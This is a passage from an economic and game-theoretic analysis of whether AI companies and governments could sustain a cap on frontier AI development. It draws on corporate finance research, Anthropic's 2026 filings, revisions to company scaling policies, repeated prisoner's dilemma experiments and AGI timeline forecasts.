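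*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested about twice as large a share of their assets and responded more than three times as strongly to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which would be expected if stock market pressure caused it. Some companies in the comparison had listed only so that existing owners could sell shares. They behaved like private companies before listing and became less responsive afterwards.

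Better data on research spending suggest the opposite. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms*, used US corporate tax returns and found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research and development. Companies also shifted investment towards research after listing and away from it after going private. This result is probably more relevant to AI developers, whose main long-term investment is research.

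All of these studies are also hard to apply to a cap, because they treat research as the long-term choice that impatient managers neglect, whereas an AI developer would also breach a cap through research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, about 60% of its $16.28 billion revenue (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If a cap let a company move some of that computing capacity to paying customers, its profits might rise at once.

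A breach, however, costs money before it earns any, because a developer has to train a model before selling it. The basic formula assumes that T arrives immediately. If it arrives many months later, an executive focused on the next quarter has less reason to breach than the formula implies. Investors also cannot reward an advance the company keeps secret.

### Evidence that investors reward distant profits

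Share prices often rise when companies sacrifice current earnings for research. Chan, Martin and Kensinger (1990), in *Corporate Research and Development Expenditures and Share Value*, examined 95 announcements of higher research spending. Shares rose on average, even when the company's earnings had fallen. The rise was confined to high-technology companies, while shares in low-technology companies fell.

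Large investors may also protect managers who take risks. *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales, 2013) studied about 800 large US companies. Companies in which institutions such as pension and mutual funds owned 10 percentage points more of the shares had roughly 7% more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Their boards were also less likely to dismiss a chief executive after profits fell. Aghion and colleagues think institutions watch managers closely enough to tell a bad decision from bad luck, which makes a long project less risky for a manager's career.

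Anthropic's stock market debut is an extreme example of investors paying for the future. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each, above the expected range, valuing it at $1.5 trillion. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 15% of its $17 billion revenue, or about $10 billion at an annual rate. If that profit continued forever without growing, it would be worth $68 billion at a required return of 15%. That is less than 5% of the valuation, and buyers paid the rest for growth.

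These investors are patient, but they are paying for profits from more capable models, which a cap would delay. At a 15% discount rate, a company whose future profits all arrived one year late would lose 1 − 1/1.15 of its value, or 13%. Anthropic's shares fell by that much on 24 November alone, for no clear reason, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Shareholders could therefore withstand a one-year pause that bound everyone. The estimate assumes that no rival gets ahead and that the company's bills are also postponed, but Anthropic's would not be.

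### Reading the risk from a company's filings

A prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, contains most of the information needed to estimate the company's risk of running out of money. Dividing its available funds by its likely yearly shortfall under the cap gives the number of years the funds would last. The risk then depends on how likely investors would be to refuse it more money.

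*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic's amended filing. On 30 September 2026 the company had $146.6 billion in liquidity, including a credit line, and about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Suppose a cap froze revenue at its third-quarter level of $68 billion a year, the commitments fell due evenly over ten years, and other costs were $20 billion a year. The company would then spend 89.5 + 20 = $109.5 billion a year, $41.5 billion more than its revenue, so its liquidity would last 3.5 years. If the chance that investors refused it more money by then were 20%, the yearly hazard rate would be −ln(0.8)/3.5, or about 0.06.

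The result is sensitive to how fast revenue grows under the cap and, even more, to when the payments fall due:

| Yearly revenue growth under the cap | Payments spread over 10 years | Payments spread over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Funds last 3.5 years | Funds last 1.1 years |
| 10% | Funds never run out, but fall to $14 billion | Funds last 1.1 years |
| 20% | Funds never run out | Funds last 1.1 years |

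The five-year column is probably too harsh because it spreads payments evenly, while payments for data centres tend to start small and rise as the buildings open. Notes to US company accounts usually list fixed purchases and lease payments for each of the next five years, and an analyst should use those figures instead.

Without a cap, Anthropic might have no shortfall. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and two more quarters at that pace would take it well past $109.5 billion a year. In this example, the cap creates the financing risk, so the added hazard, h, should reduce only the value of complying, from C/ρ to C/(ρ+h). Adding h to ρ everywhere would wrongly reduce the value of the years after a breach as well. With a ρ of 0.14 and an h of 0.06, this is equivalent to lowering C from 3 to 3 × 0.14/0.20 = 2.1.

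The chief executive may be even less patient than the owners. Kaplan and Minton (2012), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, found that 15.8% of chief executives of large US companies lost or left the job each year between 1992 and 2007, including through takeovers and bankruptcies. That is a hazard rate of 0.17. An executive who cared only about results while in the job would add this to the owners' rate of 0.14, giving a ρ of 0.31. One who had to keep a large shareholding for years after leaving would have a ρ closer to the owners'.

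| Who decides, and the financing risk | Longest lag if T = 5 | Longest lag if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, no financing risk | 5.0 years | 2.1 years |
| Owners, a hazard of 0.06 with or without the cap | 3.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Owners, a hazard of 0.06 only under the cap | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| Short-sighted chief executive, a hazard of 0.06 only under the cap | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |

Even in the last row, there are 8 months to detect a breach and respond when the temptation is strong. But if the payments fell due over five years, the same 20% chance of refusal would come within 1.1 years, and the hazard would be 0.20 a year. The short-sighted executive's limit would then be about 9 months if T were 5 and 4 months if T were 9. A company's payment schedule can therefore matter more than the return its investors require.

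### Whether large fixed commitments make a company impatient

Anthropic's filing supports the view that such commitments require quick revenue. In a passage that Kahn quotes, the company tells investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for them. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, little more than 1% of the spending it had committed to by the autumn. OpenAI is in a similar position. PitchBook (2026) puts its infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion and calls the mismatch with its uncertain revenue "existential" if growth does not accelerate.

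The opposite view is that a company committed to paying for ten years of computing has a large stake in how those years go, because it would still owe the money if a disaster or a public backlash closed its market.

The formula favours neither view at first. A payment that falls due whatever the company does comes off T, C and N equally, so it cancels out of (T−C)/(T−N). What changes the answer is bankruptcy. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so once a race would bankrupt the company, making the race even more costly does not deter them further. Founders may lose more than their shares, because they may also lose a company that they value for its own sake. The table takes 2.5 a year off each payoff in the standard example:

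| Situation | T | C | N | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed payments | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fixed payments of 2.5 a year | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.50 |
| The same, for shareholders who can walk away from losses | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The same, for founders who value the loss of the company at 3.5 a year | 2.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0.33 |

So heavy commitments can make shareholders more willing to breach an agreement and founders less willing. This applies only to a company that a race might ruin, and Anthropic was not close to ruin in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, notes that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter was small relative to its funds. The company attributed the loss mainly to computing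 bought at short notice, and its expenses also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

Fixed commitments can also raise T, an effect that seems to have had less attention. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computing capacity, so if a cap left some of it idle, a forbidden training run would cost little extra. A company that could fill the capacity with paying customers would be less tempted.

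Some of Anthropic's creditors are also its rivals. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes at least $389.9 billion of its cloud commitments to Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and SpaceXAI. Alphabet and SpaceXAI would probably sign a cap, and they would lose a major customer if complying with it bankrupted Anthropic, so they have some reason to reschedule the payments.

Overall, the commitments probably shorten horizons because they create a risk of a cash shortage, not because owners are generally impatient. They would do a good deal of harm to a cap that froze revenue, but little to one that let revenue keep growing by 10 or 20% a year.

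### Two companies, one listing

OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite decisions about going public in 2026. Altman confirmed in September that OpenAI would not list its shares that year. He said that, given everything happening with safety, it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that the company needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

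OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait, and they came first. In June, The Decoder relayed a *New York Times* report that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027. Its advisers pointed to volatile technology shares and the weak performance of SpaceX's stock after listing. The main cause of the delay seemed to be that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, when private investors had last valued OpenAI at $730 billion. PitchBook thought investors would need several more quarters of results before they could judge the company. A company worried only about its share price would also have waited, so the decision is weak evidence about OpenAI's patience.

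Staying private spares OpenAI the quarterly reports that worried the executives in Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's survey, but the company still has impatient owners. SoftBank, one of its largest backers, had been counting on a quick payoff from the listing, and SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day on news of the delay.

Anthropic went ahead, and its shares began trading on 19 November in the largest initial public offering ever (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already taken the plan to go public as proof that commercial ambition came first. He accepted that Amodei's concern about AI was genuine but wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

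That conclusion seems too quick. A listing can also reduce the risk of running out of money, which is the part of ρ most likely to cause trouble. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes in most shareholder decisions, so outside investors cannot easily force a change of course. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus warned buyers that safety measures might slow the company's progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth. The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft. Investors still paid more than the expected price, which suggests that they will accept a delay of a few weeks.

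A cap would require much more of Anthropic. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will not slow down on its own beyond admitting outside evaluators, and its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. It expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A limit on self-improving AI would therefore restrict what the company considers most valuable, which suggests a high T for the kind of cap Amodei has proposed.

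The autumn fall in AI shares then tested how steady the new owners were. Within a week of its debut, Anthropic's stock had dropped below $76, 34% under its peak of $115. Such a fall takes no cash from the company, but it makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive, because the company must give up a larger stake for each dollar. With $146.6 billion in hand before the offering, Anthropic could probably wait for a recovery. A rival with less cash could not, and a weak market would raise its hazard most in the months when a cap was also limiting its revenue. Weak markets may also lower T, since investors who doubt that AI will be profitable are less willing to fund a race. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

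A falling share price can also drive staff away. AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares and can move to a competitor, so a company whose shares sank while it complied with a cap might lose the people it needed to resume development. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, found a related problem when he compared technology companies that completed a listing with those that withdrew because the market had fallen after they filed. Listing reduced the quality of the companies' own inventions, measured by later citations, by about 40%, partly because skilled inventors left.

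### Changes of chief executive

The other signatories need to know whether a company's next chief executive would keep the cap. If 15.8% of chief executives leave each year and 30% of successors would drop the cap, the cap has a 4.7% chance of ending this way each year, a hazard rate of about 0.05. That is much lower than the 0.14 to 0.33 estimated earlier for a US presidential election. The 30% is a guess, because there is hardly any evidence on how new chief executives treat their predecessors' safety commitments.

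The average turnover rate is also a poor guide to the companies that matter. Founders or long-standing leaders run several of them, and ordinary shareholders cannot remove some of these leaders. For these companies, a yearly hazard of 0.03 to 0.05 may be more accurate than 0.17, although a sudden departure would then be a larger shock.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days he was back and most of the board was due to leave. The staff also had a financial interest, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The episode suggests that a chief executive with the support of staff and investors is hard to remove, even for a board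 that has no duty to maximise profit. It is only one case, and a chief executive who wanted to slow down might not get the same support.

A new leader can also change what the company believes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, a signatory preferred mutual restraint to breaching once it saw more than an 8% chance that acceleration would cause a disaster. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Amodei's covers AI in general and not the added danger from one company's breach. But a successor who put the chance of such a disaster at 2% could find a breach attractive even with the same investors, cash and discount rate. Anthropic lists damage to Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, so it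 considers itself significantly dependent on him.

### When companies loosened their own limits

Several AI companies have published policies on what they will do before building or releasing more dangerous models. Each company makes these promises alone, so they are not restraint agreements, but their history shows how companies treat a limit once rivals move ahead.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. The October 2024 version was more permissive. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's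 contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post on the company's finances, mentions this last point. The policy argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

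OpenAI added a similar condition to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 likewise says that the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

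Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed safety language from its mission statement, and that Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, took this as evidence that the company was putting profit ahead of safety. Competition may have played a part, but the change followed a corporate restructuring and doesn't limit what the company does, so it is weak evidence about a cap.

These revisions do not show that the companies have short horizons, because a patient company would also drop a unilateral promise and offer to join a collective one. A company that restrains itself while its rivals race receives the worst payoff in the game every year (0 in the standard example), and patience cannot make that worthwhile unless its restraint persuades others to follow. A real cap would give each company something in return for its restraint, which none of these policies did.

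They do show how long such promises last without that return. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months, and OpenAI's framework went 16 months without a competitor clause. Two changes in 45 months is a rate of about 0.53 a year. Adding this to a base rate of 0.14 would give a ρ of 0.67 and a longest tolerable lag of about 12 months when T is 5. That is a pessimistic figure for a cap, because the two companies were picked for having changed their policies and neither had a promise from a rival to protect.

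## Estimating the effect of beliefs that decisive AI is near

Decisive AI would end the contest that a cap regulates, so a signatory that expects it soon has fewer years of mutual restraint to lose by breaching. This resembles discounting the future more heavily, except that decisive AI would also bring a payoff, which could be very good or very bad depending on what each signatory had done before it arrived. The simplest starting case is a contest whose last year everyone knows.

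### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose two signatories know that decisive AI will arrive in exactly ten years and that nothing they do before then will affect what follows. Both will race in year ten because no punishment can follow, and restraint then fails in every earlier year too. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Even perfectly patient signatories, with a δ of 1, would race from the start.

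The argument requires each signatory to be certain that the rival is self-interested, that the rival is certain of the same thing about it, and so on. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt is enough to defeat the argument. In the paper's main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat. The other player, even if self-interested, then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because its first unprovoked breach would reveal that it is self-interested and end cooperation for good.

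Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone breaches has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs in the standard example and a 10% chance of a tit-for-tat player, a self-interested player will always imitate one while more than 62 rounds remain.

A ten-year cap is too short for that guarantee, but Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose. A rougher calculation gives more useful numbers. Suppose a signatory chooses between complying until the rival breaches and racing throughout, in a game of H rounds. It believes with probability p that the rival has chosen the first plan. Ignoring discounting, complying is better when

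p ≥ 1/(2H−3)

The signatory needs to be 20% confident in its rival if the game has four rounds, and only 6% confident if it has ten. (A third plan, complying until the last round and then breaching, would pay slightly more than complying throughout.)

Cooperation can survive even if both players are self-interested and both know it. In one variant of the model, it is enough that the first player is unsure whether the second knows. The first pretends not to be self-interested, and the second pretends to believe it, because both gain from delaying defection. Two governments that distrust each other's motives might therefore keep a cap for years. In another variant, each player thinks the other may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner, as in a trust dilemma. Cooperation is then possible but not certain, and it fails if only one player thinks this.

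*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller) tested the reputation model directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. The fullest evidence comes from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), which reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 players and then reported a new, longer one. In the new experiment, students at New York University played up to 30 games against changing partners. Each game lasted four or eight rounds, and the players knew which. The gain from a breach equalled the later loss per round in the "easy" version, as in the standard example, and was three times that loss in the "difficult" version.

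The table shows behaviour in the sixteenth and later games, along with the confidence in the other player that made cooperating worthwhile:

| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle versions, the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game, required the same confidence, and their rates of first-round cooperation did not differ significantly. A longer game therefore seems to help by making cooperation more valuable. If it helped only because players had trouble reasoning back through many rounds, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation.

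Players learned to breach earlier, but slowly. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation held for about six rounds in the early games and four or five in the later ones. When Embrey and colleagues simulated further learning, more than 80% of players still cooperated in the first round of the easy version after 1,000 games. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

Governments would have much less practice than these students, but their advisers can do the backward induction for them. On this evidence, a valuable cap with a known end would probably break down in its last few years, and a less valuable one might never start.

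A known end harms cooperation less when players can respond quickly. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had people play games lasting 60 seconds. When players could change their move at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was usually about 90%. It was less than half that when the minute was divided into eight rounds, and close to zero when there was only one. With one-second rounds, cooperation came close to the continuous level. For a cap, the detection lag is equivalent to the length of a round. Shortening the lag from a year to two months raises the number of rounds in ten years from 10 to 60, and lowers the confidence a signatory needs from 6% to less than 1%.

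### When the date is uncertain

No signatory knows when decisive AI will arrive, and this uncertainty makes cooperation easier to sustain. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper, shows that even a very slight departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds allows players to cooperate. If the hazard rate is constant, the expected time remaining is always the same, so signatories have no last round to reason back from.

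Let h be the hazard rate of decisive AI and r the yearly discount rate for every other reason. Let W be the final value, meaning what a signatory thinks the whole future is worth at the moment decisive AI arrives. Until then the signatory receives a payoff of X a year and has a chance of h per year of receiving W, so its expected income is X + hW a year. That income stops when decisive AI arrives, so the signatory discounts it at r + h. The whole stream is worth

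(X + hW)/(r + h)

The earlier condition for keeping a cap therefore still applies, with each payoff X replaced by X + hW and the discount rate r by r + h. Writing T′, C′ and N′ for the new payoffs gives

e^(−(r+h)L) ≥ (T′−C′)/(T′−N′)

Take T = 5, C = 3, N = 1, an r of 0.1 and a detection lag of six months. Suppose the final value is 20 for a signatory that is secretly ahead when decisive AI arrives, 10 if everyone is complying and 5 if everyone is racing. The table compares a hazard of 0.5, which implies an average wait of two years, with a hazard of 2, which implies six months:

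| | h = 0.5 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T′ = 5 + 20h | 15 | 45 |
| C′ = 3 + 10h | 8 | 23 |
| N′ = 1 + 5h | 3.5 | 11 |
| Threshold, (T′−C′)/(T′−N′) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| e^(−(r+h)L) | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Does the cap hold? | Yes | No |

The threshold hardly changes, so the cap fails mainly because decisive AI now tends to arrive before the others can respond. With these numbers, the cap stops working at a hazard of about 0.83.

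Now suppose a breach is dangerous enough to reduce its final value from 20 to 8. At a hazard of 2, T′ is 21 and C′ is 23. Breaching pays less than complying at every moment, so the cap holds however impatient the signatory is and however long the lag. The longest tolerable lag shows how the two beliefs combine:

| Hazard rate (h) | Final value of a breach 20 | Final value of a breach 12 | Final value of a breach 8 |
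|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.2 | 22 months | 2.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 10 months | 18 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 5 months | 11 months | Any lag |
| 2 | 2.5 months | 6 months | Any lag |

In the first two columns, shorter timelines always make the cap harder to keep. In the last column, they do so only until the hazard reaches about 0.6. Beyond that, the danger of being ahead begins to outweigh the extra discounting, and by a hazard of 1 the temptation to break the cap is gone. Short timelines shorten a signatory's horizon, but they also give more weight to the final values, so a signatory that thinks winning would be worse than sharing restraint becomes more reliable as decisive AI approaches.

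The worse a signatory thinks a disaster would be, the smaller the chance of disaster needed to deter it from breaching. If a safe victory is worth 20 and a disaster −20, a 30% chance of disaster reduces the final value of a breach to 8. If a disaster is worth −100, a 10% chance also reduces it to 8. Both examples assume that complying avoids the added danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh analyze a continuing risk of this kind in more detail, but without a final prize for the winner.

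The stricter risk-dominance threshold, which allows for doubt about whether the rival will comply, also depends on the final value of being overtaken. If that value is 0, the threshold at a hazard of 0.5 is 0.70, and the cap, at 0.74, still just passes. If it is −10, the threshold is 0.78 and the cap fails.

### When a cap changes the timeline

A cap that works should delay decisive AI, which gives signatories more years of restraint to protect. The formula above misses this because it uses one hazard throughout. Suppose instead that the hazard is 2 whenever anyone races but lower while everyone complies. With the original final values, breaching is worth 15.8. The value of complying depends on how much the cap slows things down:

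| Hazard while everyone complies | Value of complying |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 |
| 0.2 | 16.7 |

The cap holds if signatories expect it to reduce the hazard below about 0.25 per year, which makes the average wait for decisive AI more than four years instead of six months. This belief can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects the cap to delay decisive AI by years, they have a reason to keep it, but if everyone expects a delay of only weeks, they race and decisive AI arrives soon. A capable developer outside the agreement could prevent the longer delay, because its progress sets a minimum for the hazard.

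Delay is a benefit here because the yearly payoff of 3 before decisive AI would be worth 30 if it continued forever, at a discount rate r of 0.1, well above the final value of 10. A signatory that expected AI to cure most diseases might put the final value above 30 and count each year of delay as a loss, although it could still prefer reaching decisive AI together to winning alone.

The hazard is also unlikely to stay constant. If everyone knew the date on which it would rise from 0.2 to 2, a level at which the example cap fails, they would know when the race would start. Signatories would then have nothing to lose by breaching just before that date, and backward induction would apply again. A predictable milestone, such as a new generation of data centres opening in a known month, could therefore threaten a cap long before it arrives. Uncertainty about the date, or a cap that lowers the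 later hazard, would weaken this effect.

### Whether the race is a single decisive round

Some people think repeated-game models don't apply to AI at all. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts AI with overfishing, where damage accumulates until restraint becomes obviously worthwhile, and where countries meet often enough to punish cheats. It argues that AI has neither feature. AI progress does not use up a resource, much of the danger is invisible to rivals, and in the most pessimistic models whoever builds decisive AI first gains a permanent lead. The loser would also lack a nuclear power's ability to retaliate after an attack. In that case, the payoffs in later rounds are irrelevant, and each side should race unless it fears the consequences of winning.

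The hazard model qualifies this claim, because the race comes close to a single round only when decisive AI is likely to arrive within one detection lag. The chance that it arrives before anyone responds to a breach is 1 − e^(−hL), where h is the annual hazard and L is the lag in years. With a six-month lag, the chance is 5% at a hazard of 0.1, 22% at 0.5 and 63% at 2. At a hazard of 2, shortening the lag to one month lowers the chance to 15%, and the example cap then holds.

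A breach also has to produce a lasting advantage. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes the belief that AI will soon be able to do all AI research from the belief that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Davidson thinks recent evidence strongly supports the first belief but only moderately supports the second. AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic without a shortage of computing power holding it back, but such a shortage could still appear later. In the model, the first belief raises h, while the second mainly raises the final value of being ahead. A signatory that holds only the first belief will therefore see much less reason to breach than one that holds both.

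*Why AGI is not like climate change* itself offers a strong objection to the single-round view. If racing makes a developer more likely to lose control of its system, the winner's prize may not exist. Theft and freely available models could also shrink a lead. But the post adds that the prize need not be real to cause a race, as long as decision-makers believe in it.

### What forecasters expect

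Forecasts of advanced AI differ enough to change the answer for the example cap. Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. In November 2026, Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028, according to a Digg report that month.

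An outside panel expects a more demanding milestone to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, put the chance of this at 80%, with a median date of 2047 if it happens this century. The median expert said 2050.

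A probability P over n years converts to a yearly hazard of −ln(1−P)/n, the formula used earlier for elections. If Legg's 65% covers about 1.1 years, his hazard is −ln(0.35)/1.1, or 0.95. Half of the superforecasters' 80%, or 40%, falls before their median date, about 20.5 years from now, which gives a hazard of −ln(0.6)/20.5, or 0.025. If Hassabis's forecast means an even chance within two and a half years, his hazard is 0.28.

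The table applies these hazards to the example cap:

| Forecast | Yearly hazard | Longest lag if a breach has a final value of 20 | Longest lag if it has a final value of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.025 | 5.3 years | 5.9 years |
| Hassabis | 0.28 | 17 months | 3.2 years |
| Legg | 0.95 | 5 months | 4.0 years |

With a six-month lag and a final value of 20, the cap would hold for a signatory that accepted Hassabis's forecast and narrowly fail for one that accepted Legg's.

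None of these milestones is decisive AI as defined here. A model could match most people at most mental tasks without giving its owner a lasting advantage, especially if rivals were only a few months behind. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that Legg's minimal AGI would be decisive could multiply the hazard by 0.3, which gives 0.29. Disagreement about what AGI would do can therefore matter as much as disagreement about when it will arrive.

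METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. Public models had reached up to 27 hours. At the same pace, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, after 6.2 more doublings, which would take 22 months, until the autumn of 2028.

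This date fits Hassabis's forecast, but it is an extrapolation and does not give a hazard by itself. Nobody has established how long a task AI must be able to complete to be decisive. Still, the steady doubling suggests the hazard is rising, so a cap might be hardest to keep in its later years.

The most aggressive reading of the evidence is in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which argues that Anthropic has probably already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

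Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version of its report on Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Rivals deciding whether to keep a cap would therefore have to estimate h without some of the best data on it.

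Past accuracy gives some reason to lean towards the shorter forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months would typically have taken 6 to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's two and a half years in the same way gives 2.5 to 7.5 years, or a hazard between 0.28 and 0.09. However, errors over several months may not carry over to forecasts of several years, and company leaders benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

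Forecasts also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and finds that all but one of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, reports only slightly shorter timelines after the group improved its model. If a signatory's h can double or halve within a year, a cap needs a detection lag short enough for the shortest timeline the signatory is likely to adopt, which is hard to predict from its current estimate.

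### Evidence from interest rates

Bond prices might show what investors expect, and investors lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting transformative AI should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. When people save less, borrowers must pay higher rates.

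In the simplest version, the real interest rate is the sum of people's ordinary impatience, the yearly chance of extinction, and expected growth multiplied by how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, the multiplier is 1 and there is no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues take as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

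Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates, both in data from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada and in data from surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

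Rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought this was evidence against 30% growth any time soon, but that it could not be used to tell 5% growth from 3%. In the simplest model, a 2.75% rate also means that investors see an average extinction hazard of at most 0.0275 a year over those 30 years, and that maximum assumes growth and impatience add nothing to the rate.

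Several economists doubt that rates are such a clear signal. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" isn't a single thing, so its effect on saving is less predictable. The economist Caleb Maresca has built models with opposite results. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who are wealthy when AI arrives will control more of its labour, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand and interest rates rise substantially. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe assets falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

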